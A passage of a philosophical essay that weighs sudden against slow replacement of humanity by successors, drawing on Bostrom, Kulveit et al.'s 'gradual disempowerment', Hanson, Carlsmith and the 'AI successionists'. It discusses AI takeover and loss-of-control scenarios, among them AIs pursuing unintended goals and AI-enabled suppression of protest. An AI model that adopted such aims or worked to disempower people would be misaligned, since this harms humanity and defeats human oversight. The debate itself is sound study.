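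People who think life is usually a benefit will count the extra generations differently, but they can also ask how many people bear the burdens and how heavy those burdens are.

### Stopping at once or shrinking by 1% a year

Suppose there are eight billion people, 100 million of each age, and everyone works from 20 to 65 and lives to exactly 80. There are then three workers for every retired person, and each worker supports an average of 0.78 children and retired people.

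If births stop at once, the first decades are easier for workers, because children grow up and no new ones are born. After twenty years, each worker supports only 0.33 other people. The burden returns to its original level after about 46 years and then rises fast. After 50 years there is one worker for every retired person, and after 65 years there are no workers. The 1.5 billion people still alive are then all over 65, and they live another seven and a half years on average. Together, that is about 11 billion years of life with nobody of working age to look after them.

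If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year, the number of people after *t* years is

8,000,000,000 × 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>

and it takes about 1,580 years to fall to 1,000. This is not an exotic rate of decline. With thirty years between generations, it means about 1.5 children per woman, as in many European countries today. Once the balance of ages has settled, there are 2.2 workers for every retired person instead of three. But there are also fewer children, and the two changes almost cancel out. Each worker supports 0.77 other people, very slightly fewer than in a population that isn't shrinking.

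| | Births stop at once | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until fewer than 1,000 people are left | About 80 years | About 1,580 years |
| People born after the decline begins | None | About 6.5 billion |
| Workers for each retired person | Falls from 3 to 0 | About 2.2 |

In the slow decline, life becomes hard when there are too few people to keep a modern society going. If that takes a million people, the hard period begins about 690 years before the population reaches 1,000. Only about 1.8 million people are alive when it begins or born afterwards, and together they live about 100 million years. So the sudden stop leaves about 800 times as many people in serious difficulty, for about 100 times as many years in total.

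By these totals the slow decline is much better. A contractualist who refuses to add up different people's complaints may see less of a difference, because even a slow decline leaves a last old person with nobody to call, and the worst-off individual does about equally badly either way. Benatar would count the 6.5 billion extra births among the harms of a slow decline, and on his view they might well outweigh the harms it avoids.

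In a sudden replacement, the next generation consists of successors, who could drive the ambulances and staff the care homes. If they are willing and able to do so, the number of workers need not fall, and the main argument for a slow replacement disappears. But nearly everyone now under thirty who wanted a human child would still go without one, which would be about three billion people if all of them wanted one. In a slow replacement, most people could have at least one child until close to the end. Raising a successor would presumably be an adequate substitute for some people and not for others, as adoption is.

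### When slow is worse

A slow replacement can also spread a small harm over an enormous number of people. Suppose a sudden replacement deprives each of eight billion people of the equivalent of five years of good life, a total of 40 billion years. Suppose a slow one leaves humans living alongside successors who own most of the land and make most of the decisions, which makes each human life 1% worse. If the human population stays at eight billion, the slow replacement will have caused as much harm as the sudden one after 500 years. If the population averages four billion over ten million years, the slow replacement will have caused 10,000 times as much harm as the sudden one.

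Somebody who doesn't add up small harms can ignore this result, since losing 1% is grounds for a mild complaint and losing five years is grounds for a serious one. The problem also doesn't arise in the slow cases among the original four, because people in them never notice the replacement. But a real overlap between humans and very different successors might be uncomfortable for humans throughout, in which case a longer overlap would make more people uncomfortable.

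A slow replacement can also harm people alive today who want to take part in it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, observes that many people would like to become posthuman themselves instead of leaving it to their descendants. If what is desirable depends on the people alive now, then even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would die before it happened. Bostrom doesn't endorse that premise. But when the successors are existing people who have changed, rather than new people who replace them, a rapid replacement harms fewer of those who want to take part.

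### Bangs and whimpers

Bostrom's paper is better known for sorting existential disasters into four kinds, two of which differ partly in speed. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through an accident or an act of destruction. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but then develops in a direction that leads gradually and irrevocably to the loss of nearly everything we value. (The others are "crunches", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, and "shrieks", in which it becomes posthuman in a way that realises very little of what is possible and desirable.)

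A sudden replacement by happy successors is not a bang, because intelligent life continues. A whimper can be violent. One of Bostrom's examples is a war in the distant future in which hostile aliens conquer a civilisation that has spread across many galaxies, which he classes as a whimper only because the conquest would take so long.

Bostrom's other main example is evolution, which favours whatever reproduces fastest. His *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways evolution could go wrong among minds that run on computers. They might hand over one mental function after another to more efficient specialised software, until no conscious mind was left. Or they might stay conscious but work all the time, because those who gave up jokes, games and friendship would outcompete the rest.

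A small disadvantage is enough to eliminate a trait if competition lasts. Suppose one being in a million has no interest in music, and such beings therefore increase 1% a year faster than the rest. After about 1,390 years, half the population has no interest in music, and 700 years later 99.9% has none. If the advantage is only 0.01% a year, it takes about 140,000 years to reach half. Ten million years is long enough for practically any steady disadvantage to eliminate a trait.

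This seems to count against slow replacement, which gives selection longer to work on humans, but the same pressures would act on the successors after a sudden one. If the successors could copy themselves, they might evolve much faster than we do. The danger is a long period of uncontrolled competition, whoever the competitors are. Bostrom proposes a remedy he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a sufficiently powerful machine. It could restrain or tax those who sacrificed everything to growth. An early singleton might protect what we value during a slow replacement or after a fast one, but it could also impose somebody's mistakes on everyone, and some of Bostrom's shrieks begin this way.

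Contractualists will find a slow replacement hard to condemn because, unlike a sudden one, which kills people, it may have no victims. If the last conscious minds fade out painlessly, the unconscious minds that remain can't have a complaint against it.

### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss that could begin much sooner, in which AI deprives humanity of nearly all its influence without any machine seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people's interests tolerably well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think an even bigger reason may be that none of these systems can work without people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Even dictators need human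 soldiers, who may refuse to shoot.

If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose out to companies that didn't. Governments would get their revenue by taxing AI profits, and would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil-rich states, which can often ignore people whose taxes they don't need.

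Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America today, many of whom produce remarkable art while their cultures remain marginal in the countries they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems can use them more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

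Such an ending would be hard to fault by Alexander's standard, because nobody would need to kill, imprison or rob anyone. Rights to life, liberty and property protect people less well from becoming unnecessary than from conquest. For example, people might sell their land at the market price and later be unable to buy any back.

"Gradual" means something different here from what it means in the four cases. Kulveit and colleagues use it for a change that involves no sudden jump or coup. Such a loss of influence could take several decades, which would be sudden on a scale that runs from a century to ten million years. Part of their worry is about speed. They note that societies have slowly developed cultural "antibodies" by learning to recognise the dangers of new technologies, such as spam and addictive social media. If AI makes culture change faster, people will have less time to develop them.

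### Would people notice and resist?

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might fail to stop the process. Prosperity could hide it, since in their simplified model wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only later, though still before machines have taken over every task. Attempts to help could also make matters worse. If governments paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would come to depend on the state just when it no longer needed them. By the time people had reason to protest, police forces with advanced AI might be able to predict protests and prevent them.

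Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that scenarios like this one treat the public as passive and include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. He expects people to fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers when they went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He adds that people tend to push back when they feel they are losing their freedom, and that today's threatened workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries with different institutions will also adopt AI in different ways, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose their influence at the same time.

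His most original suggestion is that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval big enough to redirect AI development before any such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment might then frighten people into preventing it.

Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth, but this doesn't show that people would stop it. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breakers' revolts were often short-lived. Governments can also suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. More importantly, all his historical examples come from societies that needed human workers. A strike works because the employer loses something when people stay at home. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which the employer would lose nothing, so the precedents apply best to the early stages, when people still have something to withhold. Jedlička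 himself warns against assuming that societies will correct their mistakes because they have often done so before.

Resistance might save humanity's influence, but if he is right about the fighting, it could also mean violence between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. A long transition would leave more time for both the resistance and the violence.

### How much time does slowness give?

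The usual argument for a slow replacement is that people can correct mistakes, but whether they can depends on more than how many years they have. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. This requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, repeating these steps until they succeed. But the warning signs may come late, the people in charge may be unable to decide, or they may act at the wrong time. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose this kind of control without any machine gaining it, and that AI far below superhuman intelligence could be enough to cause the loss.

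The speed of the change therefore matters relative to how fast people react. Suppose it takes twenty years for the warning signs to appear and another twenty for people to agree on a response. If their power to reverse the change halves every five years, they will have 0.4% of it left by the time they act. If it halves every twenty years, they will have 25%, and if it halves every thousand years, 97%. Slowing the change down helps a great deal until people can react in time, and very little after that.

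A very slow replacement can do harm because people may not notice it. If they notice a change only when at least 5% of it happens within a 75-year lifetime, they will overlook any steady replacement that takes more than 1,500 years. In a replacement that takes ten million years, a lifetime covers 0.00075% of the change. Unless people kept comparing themselves with records of the past, they might have the best chance of correcting a mistake if the change took several centuries. They would have time to respond, and their grandparents could still tell them what had been different.

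The time available also depends on when the change becomes irreversible, which may be long before it is complete. If everyone stopped having children today, people could change their minds for about 45 years, until the youngest girls were too old to have them. If the population shrank by 1% a year, it would take over 1,200 years to fall to 40,000, and until then it would be large enough to recover by any of the estimates. In both cases, people would know how long they had left to reconsider.

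The slow declines that Bostrom calls "whimpers" may leave people little time to change course. He warns that harmful competition or a race to colonise space might be difficult or impossible to halt once it has begun, and that the only way to avoid the outcome may be to prevent the process from starting. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same concern about handing economies and armies over to AI. If a change took ten thousand years but nobody could stop it after the first thirty, people would have less time to reconsider than if births ended immediately.

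## Is replacement by AI only a faster form of change that was coming anyway?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that even without AI, our descendants will come to have values we would find strange or repellent, and that AI mainly brings that change forward. People who fear replacement by AI often compare it with a future in which humans stay much as they are, which Hanson thinks won't happen. If he is right, someone who is calm about slow change but alarmed by AI is objecting to little more than the speed of the change.

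### Hanson's argument

Hanson has made the argument in several forms since 2012. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human culture is very plastic, so people can grow up with very different values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, values have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
4. So even without AI, our descendants will soon have values that are foreign to us.
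5. If this happens soon enough, we will still be alive, and those descendants will be more powerful than we are.

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints Robin Hanson's short reply to the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which addresses the last step. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines might surpass us at everything from manufacturing to charisma, and might incidentally destroy what we value, since we would have nothing to offer them. Hanson replaced the machines in this warning with "descendants" and thought it still made sense. In his view, conflict arises whenever values change a lot within one lifetime, because older people then have to live among younger, stronger people whose values they dislike, and it makes little difference whether the younger ones are machines.

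Hanson's figures for economic growth show why this problem is fairly new. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying, in defense of his argument, that the economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago doubling took 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took a quarter of a million. At these rates, the economy doubles more than five times in a life of 80 years today. Over a life that long, it would have grown by about 6% a few hundred years ago and by about 0.02% in the time of the foragers. If values keep pace with the economy, they barely changed during a forager's life.

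How much values have changed depends on how we describe them. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected that people's ways of getting what they want have changed while core aims, such as happiness, have not. Hanson replied that the ancients cared less about happiness than we do. He also pointed out that a person who loves a song could be said to value that song, hip hop, music, or anything complex and skilful that people enjoy. He knows of no principle for choosing among these descriptions. Almost everything has changed since Plato's day if we use the narrowest descriptions, but hardly anything has if we use the broadest. Hanson's own examples, such as religion, marriage and respect for the old, fall in between.

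His conclusion is also about values rather than species. People 500 years from now could have values we detest and still be *Homo sapiens*, so the change he predicts without AI would not replace humanity. He challenges people who want their values to survive, but his argument has much less force against someone who, like Bernard Williams, sides with human beings because they are human.

### A thousand years in a decade

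Hanson has imagined culture changing a hundred times faster than it does now, so that ten years would bring as much change as a thousand at the present pace. That is twice the minimum acceleration he predicts. If the economy sped up equally, it would double about every eight weeks. In the 25 years between a mother's birth and her daughter's, culture would change as much as it would in 2,500 years at today's pace. That is more change than separates us from Plato, because for most of the time since he lived, culture changed more slowly than it does now.

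Even at this speed, ten million years' worth of change would take 100,000 years. But judging by these figures, human culture would probably become unrecognisable in far less than ten million years. People who feel calm about slow evolution may be picturing descendants with odd bodies but familiar values, and Hanson gives them reason to expect values to change long before bodies do.

The most obvious problem with fitting a thousand years of change into a decade is that people alive at the start would still be alive at the end. Hanson admits that older minds might hope to retire peacefully and live off their investments, but could not be sure that the new majority would respect their property. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that the economy could double every year and "we'd still be adapting". Asked who "we" are, Hanson answers that he means whoever dominates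 the economy. In a world run by AI, that might not include any humans.

It is less clear that speed is bad apart from the overlap. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that powerful AIs would want things nobody intended and would kill us in pursuing them. Hanson thinks the same reasoning would apply to any descendants who changed under selection or training. Some people told him that AI is different because it might change faster. He answered that he saw no reason to care about "clock time" instead of the rate of events those creatures experience.

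We can test Hanson's claim that clock time doesn't matter in itself by imagining everything sped up at once. Suppose people lived and talked a hundred times faster than we do, growing up in ten weeks and dying at about ten months. A decade of their history would contain the same lives and conversations as a thousand years of ours. It is hard to see what would be worse about it, so Hanson seems right on this point.

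Even in a fast transition to AI, human pregnancies, childhoods and elections would take as long as they do now. Change can be too fast only in relation to something that stays slow. Overlap is one example, because human lifespans stay the same while the world around them changes faster.

Another example is the time people need to work out which changes are worth having. A commenter on the post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* hopes that people will eventually be able to judge the direction of value drift in detail. The commenter thinks this is worth waiting for, since ten years is very little out of a billion. If it took 200 years of study, values would drift for 200 years at the present pace before anyone could judge the result, and a hundred times faster they would drift by 20,000 years' worth. This would be a loss even if no human lived to see it. But if AI also made the study a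 hundred times faster, people would be no worse off than at the present pace.

Hanson doubts that waiting would help. He told Grace that if engineers in 1960 had thought about computers for twenty years before building any, they probably would not have come up with much. He is right that people often learn by trying things, but people who created bad successors might not be able to scrap them and try again, as an engineer could with a bad computer.

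In another of the conversations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the rate of change probably matters most. He thinks people can accept each generation changing by 1%, even if this leads to a very different future, but that an abrupt takeover is more worrying, partly because we would have much less influence over what replaces us. But slow change would also give us little influence. At 1% a generation, half of our traits would take about 1,700 years to disappear, and nobody now alive would have a say in most of those losses.

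### What would the ancient Greeks think of us?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to leave a future of almost no value. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, and concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

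Carlsmith accepts that human values have changed greatly, but he suspects Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers after they had reflected on them. We should consider, as with the European from 1300, what a Greek would think after hearing our reasons. Carlsmith's example is slavery, which Aristotle defended. If we could explain to Aristotle why no one is by nature another person's property, he might agree. If so, preventing later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

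Mowshowitz is similarly hopeful about religion. He thinks people worshipped Apollo largely for practical benefits and would stop minding the loss of that worship if they learned it had none. Hanson replies by listing changes he thinks the ancients would dislike, including less devotion to family, more promiscuity and less respect for elders. He also thinks arguments rarely change anyone's values, because people mostly go along with the world they live in.

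If he is right, a long visit would be a poor test of what the Greeks would think on reflection. Aaronson suggests that Plato might find our world ordinary after ten years in it, but he might just have grown used to us. We may also judge our own case too generously. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that values typically change at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust them.

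Hanson often points out that we are glad our ancestors didn't stop us from becoming what we are. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost everyone is glad that they were created and not people with different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't created beings with other values. He would ask instead whether the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more Greek.

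Either answer weakens Hanson's argument. If the Greeks would be glad, then the changes since their time are no precedent for accepting changes that destroy what we value. If they would be horrified even after hearing all our reasons, then following their example would risk a future that horrifies us in the same way. Even if human values would eventually drift until the world was worthless by our standards, that would be no reason to bring about such a world sooner. Carlsmith concludes that people who care about the future would then have a reason to guide that drift as well.

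In notes published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says AI isn't that much worse than other scenarios in how much future value it is likely to destroy. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that replacement by AI is acceptable, because someone could agree with him and conclude that all the scenarios are bad, including the slow ones.

Hanson could still say that a future may be good even if we would hate it. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, although he doesn't share those values. Anyone that tolerant can accept a lot of drift in values. But Hanson told Mowshowitz that he would be disappointed by a future of vast uniformity, and that he would wish nobody had built AI if the result seemed worse to him than humanity living a while longer and then dying out. So he also cares where the change leads,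 though he finds such judgments hard to make.

### The trouble with guiding later generations

In his 2012 comment, Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything that affects them. He notes that this would probably require AI whose goals people could specify exactly. All the developers would also have to agree on good values, unless the first to succeed could stop everyone else. He is wary of giving anyone that much power, but admits that the approach is worth considering.

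Carlsmith denies that choosing what sort of beings will exist is the same as brainwashing them. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If you divert the boulder towards a button that will create Bill, who follows moral rules, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. But he adds that training an AI today is not much like creating a mind from scratch, so worries about brainwashing are more serious there. According to a response posted with Hanson's comment, developers who can build either an AI that is friendly to humans or one that is not determine what it is like whichever they choose, and they are no less responsible if they choose the easier design.

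Even so, Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with controlling the values of future humans, and thinks that people who want to control the values of AIs should be too. He doesn't want anyone to fix today's values permanently, because that would leave no room for moral progress. In *On the abolition of man*, he adds that our values include pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards people whose values differ from ours. Someone trying to pass on those values would have to leave later generations some freedom to reject our other values.

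C. S. Lewis's worry that one age could come to rule all later ones connects this discomfort to the speed of replacement. In a passage reprinted in the post *C. S. Lewis on value lock-in*, he adds that only a small minority within that age would hold the power. If AI replaced humanity this century, that minority could be a few AI developers.

### Is AI different in kind?

If Hanson is right that AI differs from our other descendants mainly in speed, slowing the change should remove most of the objection to it. But people could object to replacement by AI at any speed if AI differs in its origin, its values or its capacity for experience.

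Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs would be "literally our descendants". He defines "genes" as whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and thinks that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AIs will carry our genes and pass them on because people are training them to express things like laughter, friendship, music and law. He compares people who fear AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case settlers in space became more numerous and powerful. Those settlers don't exist yet, and they would be our descendants as much as anybody on Earth.

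A response to Hanson's 2012 comment points out that we could also call a computer virus our child, but wouldn't treat it like one. Hanson could answer that a virus doesn't laugh or make friends. But then what matters is whether AIs have the traits we care about, and calling them descendants doesn't settle that. He also says that fighting our descendants would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants. That may be true, but an evolutionary mistake, such as becoming a nun, need not be morally wrong.

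Values are a more promising way to distinguish replacement by AI from ordinary generational change. Another reply to Hanson's comment jokes that human generations disagree about relatively trivial things, such as which god to believe in or which enemies to kill, whereas an AI might want to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. Hanson thinks such comparisons are unfair because they set AIs of the far future against humans of today. He expects early AIs to be a lot like us, unlike humans of the far future. A fair comparison would give both the same amount of time to change.

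Carlsmith thinks this part of Hanson's case is weak because Hanson concludes too quickly that AIs trained to fit into a human economy will have values like ours. Laws that protect people might also stop working if AIs held most of the hard power. A commenter on his essay defends Hanson by arguing that AIs wouldn't necessarily side with one another against humans, just as clever people have never banded together to overthrow everyone else.

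Another reason to expect a difference is that children learn their parents' values with brains that evolution has already shaped. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that raising an AI like a child would not work unless it learned under similar constraints. Another replies that imitation seems to be working for language models so far, and may keep working while humans remain a large part of the economy. If brains limit how far human values can drift, AIs could develop values that humans can't. But natural selection could remove that limit by remaking the brain over ten million years, and genetic engineers could do so much sooner. Over a long enough time, this difference between humans and AIs may be largely one of speed.

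Consciousness is harder to explain as a difference in speed. However strange human culture became over the next thousand years, the people in it would almost certainly be conscious, but AIs might not be. Grace says she doesn't like the idea of a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. Hanson suspects that joy is common among minds, whereas he takes Yudkowsky and Soares to think it is rare. He suggested to Grace that customers would want conscious AIs, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace wasn't convinced, and thought people might prefer assistants and cooks who felt nothing.

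If successors felt nothing, a slow replacement would end in the same empty world as a fast one. Going slowly would help only if people used the time to learn how to detect consciousness. Hanson thinks we will never find physical proof of consciousness. If he is right, we still wouldn't know whether successors were conscious even after waiting a thousand years.

### Defenders and opponents in 2025 and 2026

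Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "worthy successor", held in New York in September 2025 and attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Samuel calls people who want AI to replace humanity "AI successionists" and says their view is becoming highly influential. Attendees didn't necessarily hold this view, but the organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, told one speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that most people in the room disagreed with him.

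Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should consider letting it. Like Shiller's argument from well-being, this argument gives us little reason to hurry. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. The researcher's reason is close to Hanson's and would apply equally at any speed.

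Some defenders of replacement want it to happen quickly. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, believes the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems. According to Vox, he thinks the best thing we can do is develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. But if the universe already tends that way, it is hard to see why we would need to help the process along, let alone speed it up.

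Hanson has a more practical reason not to delay. He has warned that human cultures may be drifting in directions that will make them decline. *Robin Hanson*, an episode of Faggella's interview series The Trajectory, summarises his view as a warning that humanity is losing the adaptability that once made civilisations robust. He has said he would be more optimistic about solving the problem if people developed roughly human-level AI before our present civilisation falls. If he is right, waiting is seriously risky, because a declining civilisation might lose the chance to create any successors. But this is a reason to build AI before the decline, which people could do without letting it replace them.

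Opponents don't usually object to the pace either. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and the speaker who disagreed with Faggella's audience, said he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, urges people to remain "profoundly human". Taken at face value, both positions would rule out a slow replacement by AI as well as a fast one.

Samuel opposes the successionists but agrees with them that we can't expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years. She notes that farming changed our ancestors' diet, which changed the shape of our jaws. She therefore wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to accept, instead of one that defends humans exactly as they are. People who object to replacement by AI but would welcome a very gradual improvement of our species care partly about pace, but they also require that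 our successors descend from us and that each generation approve of the changes.

Arguments for slowing AI down apply to replacement when they concern irreversible choices. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, lists slowing the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid increase in AI's abilities) as one way to keep our options open. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could gradually lose their influence, which is also a reason to slow down, because people without influence couldn't reverse important decisions.

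A successionist could object that keeping our options open is pointless if we already know which one we will choose. If many people, after fifty years of living with AIs, would rather leave the world to a wise and affectionate AI than to children of their own, then perhaps they should agree to it now. But nobody knows yet whether people will feel that way, and those fifty years would give them evidence they lack today, provided the AIs hadn't simply charmed them into that preference. This is a good reason to wait several decades, but not ten million years.
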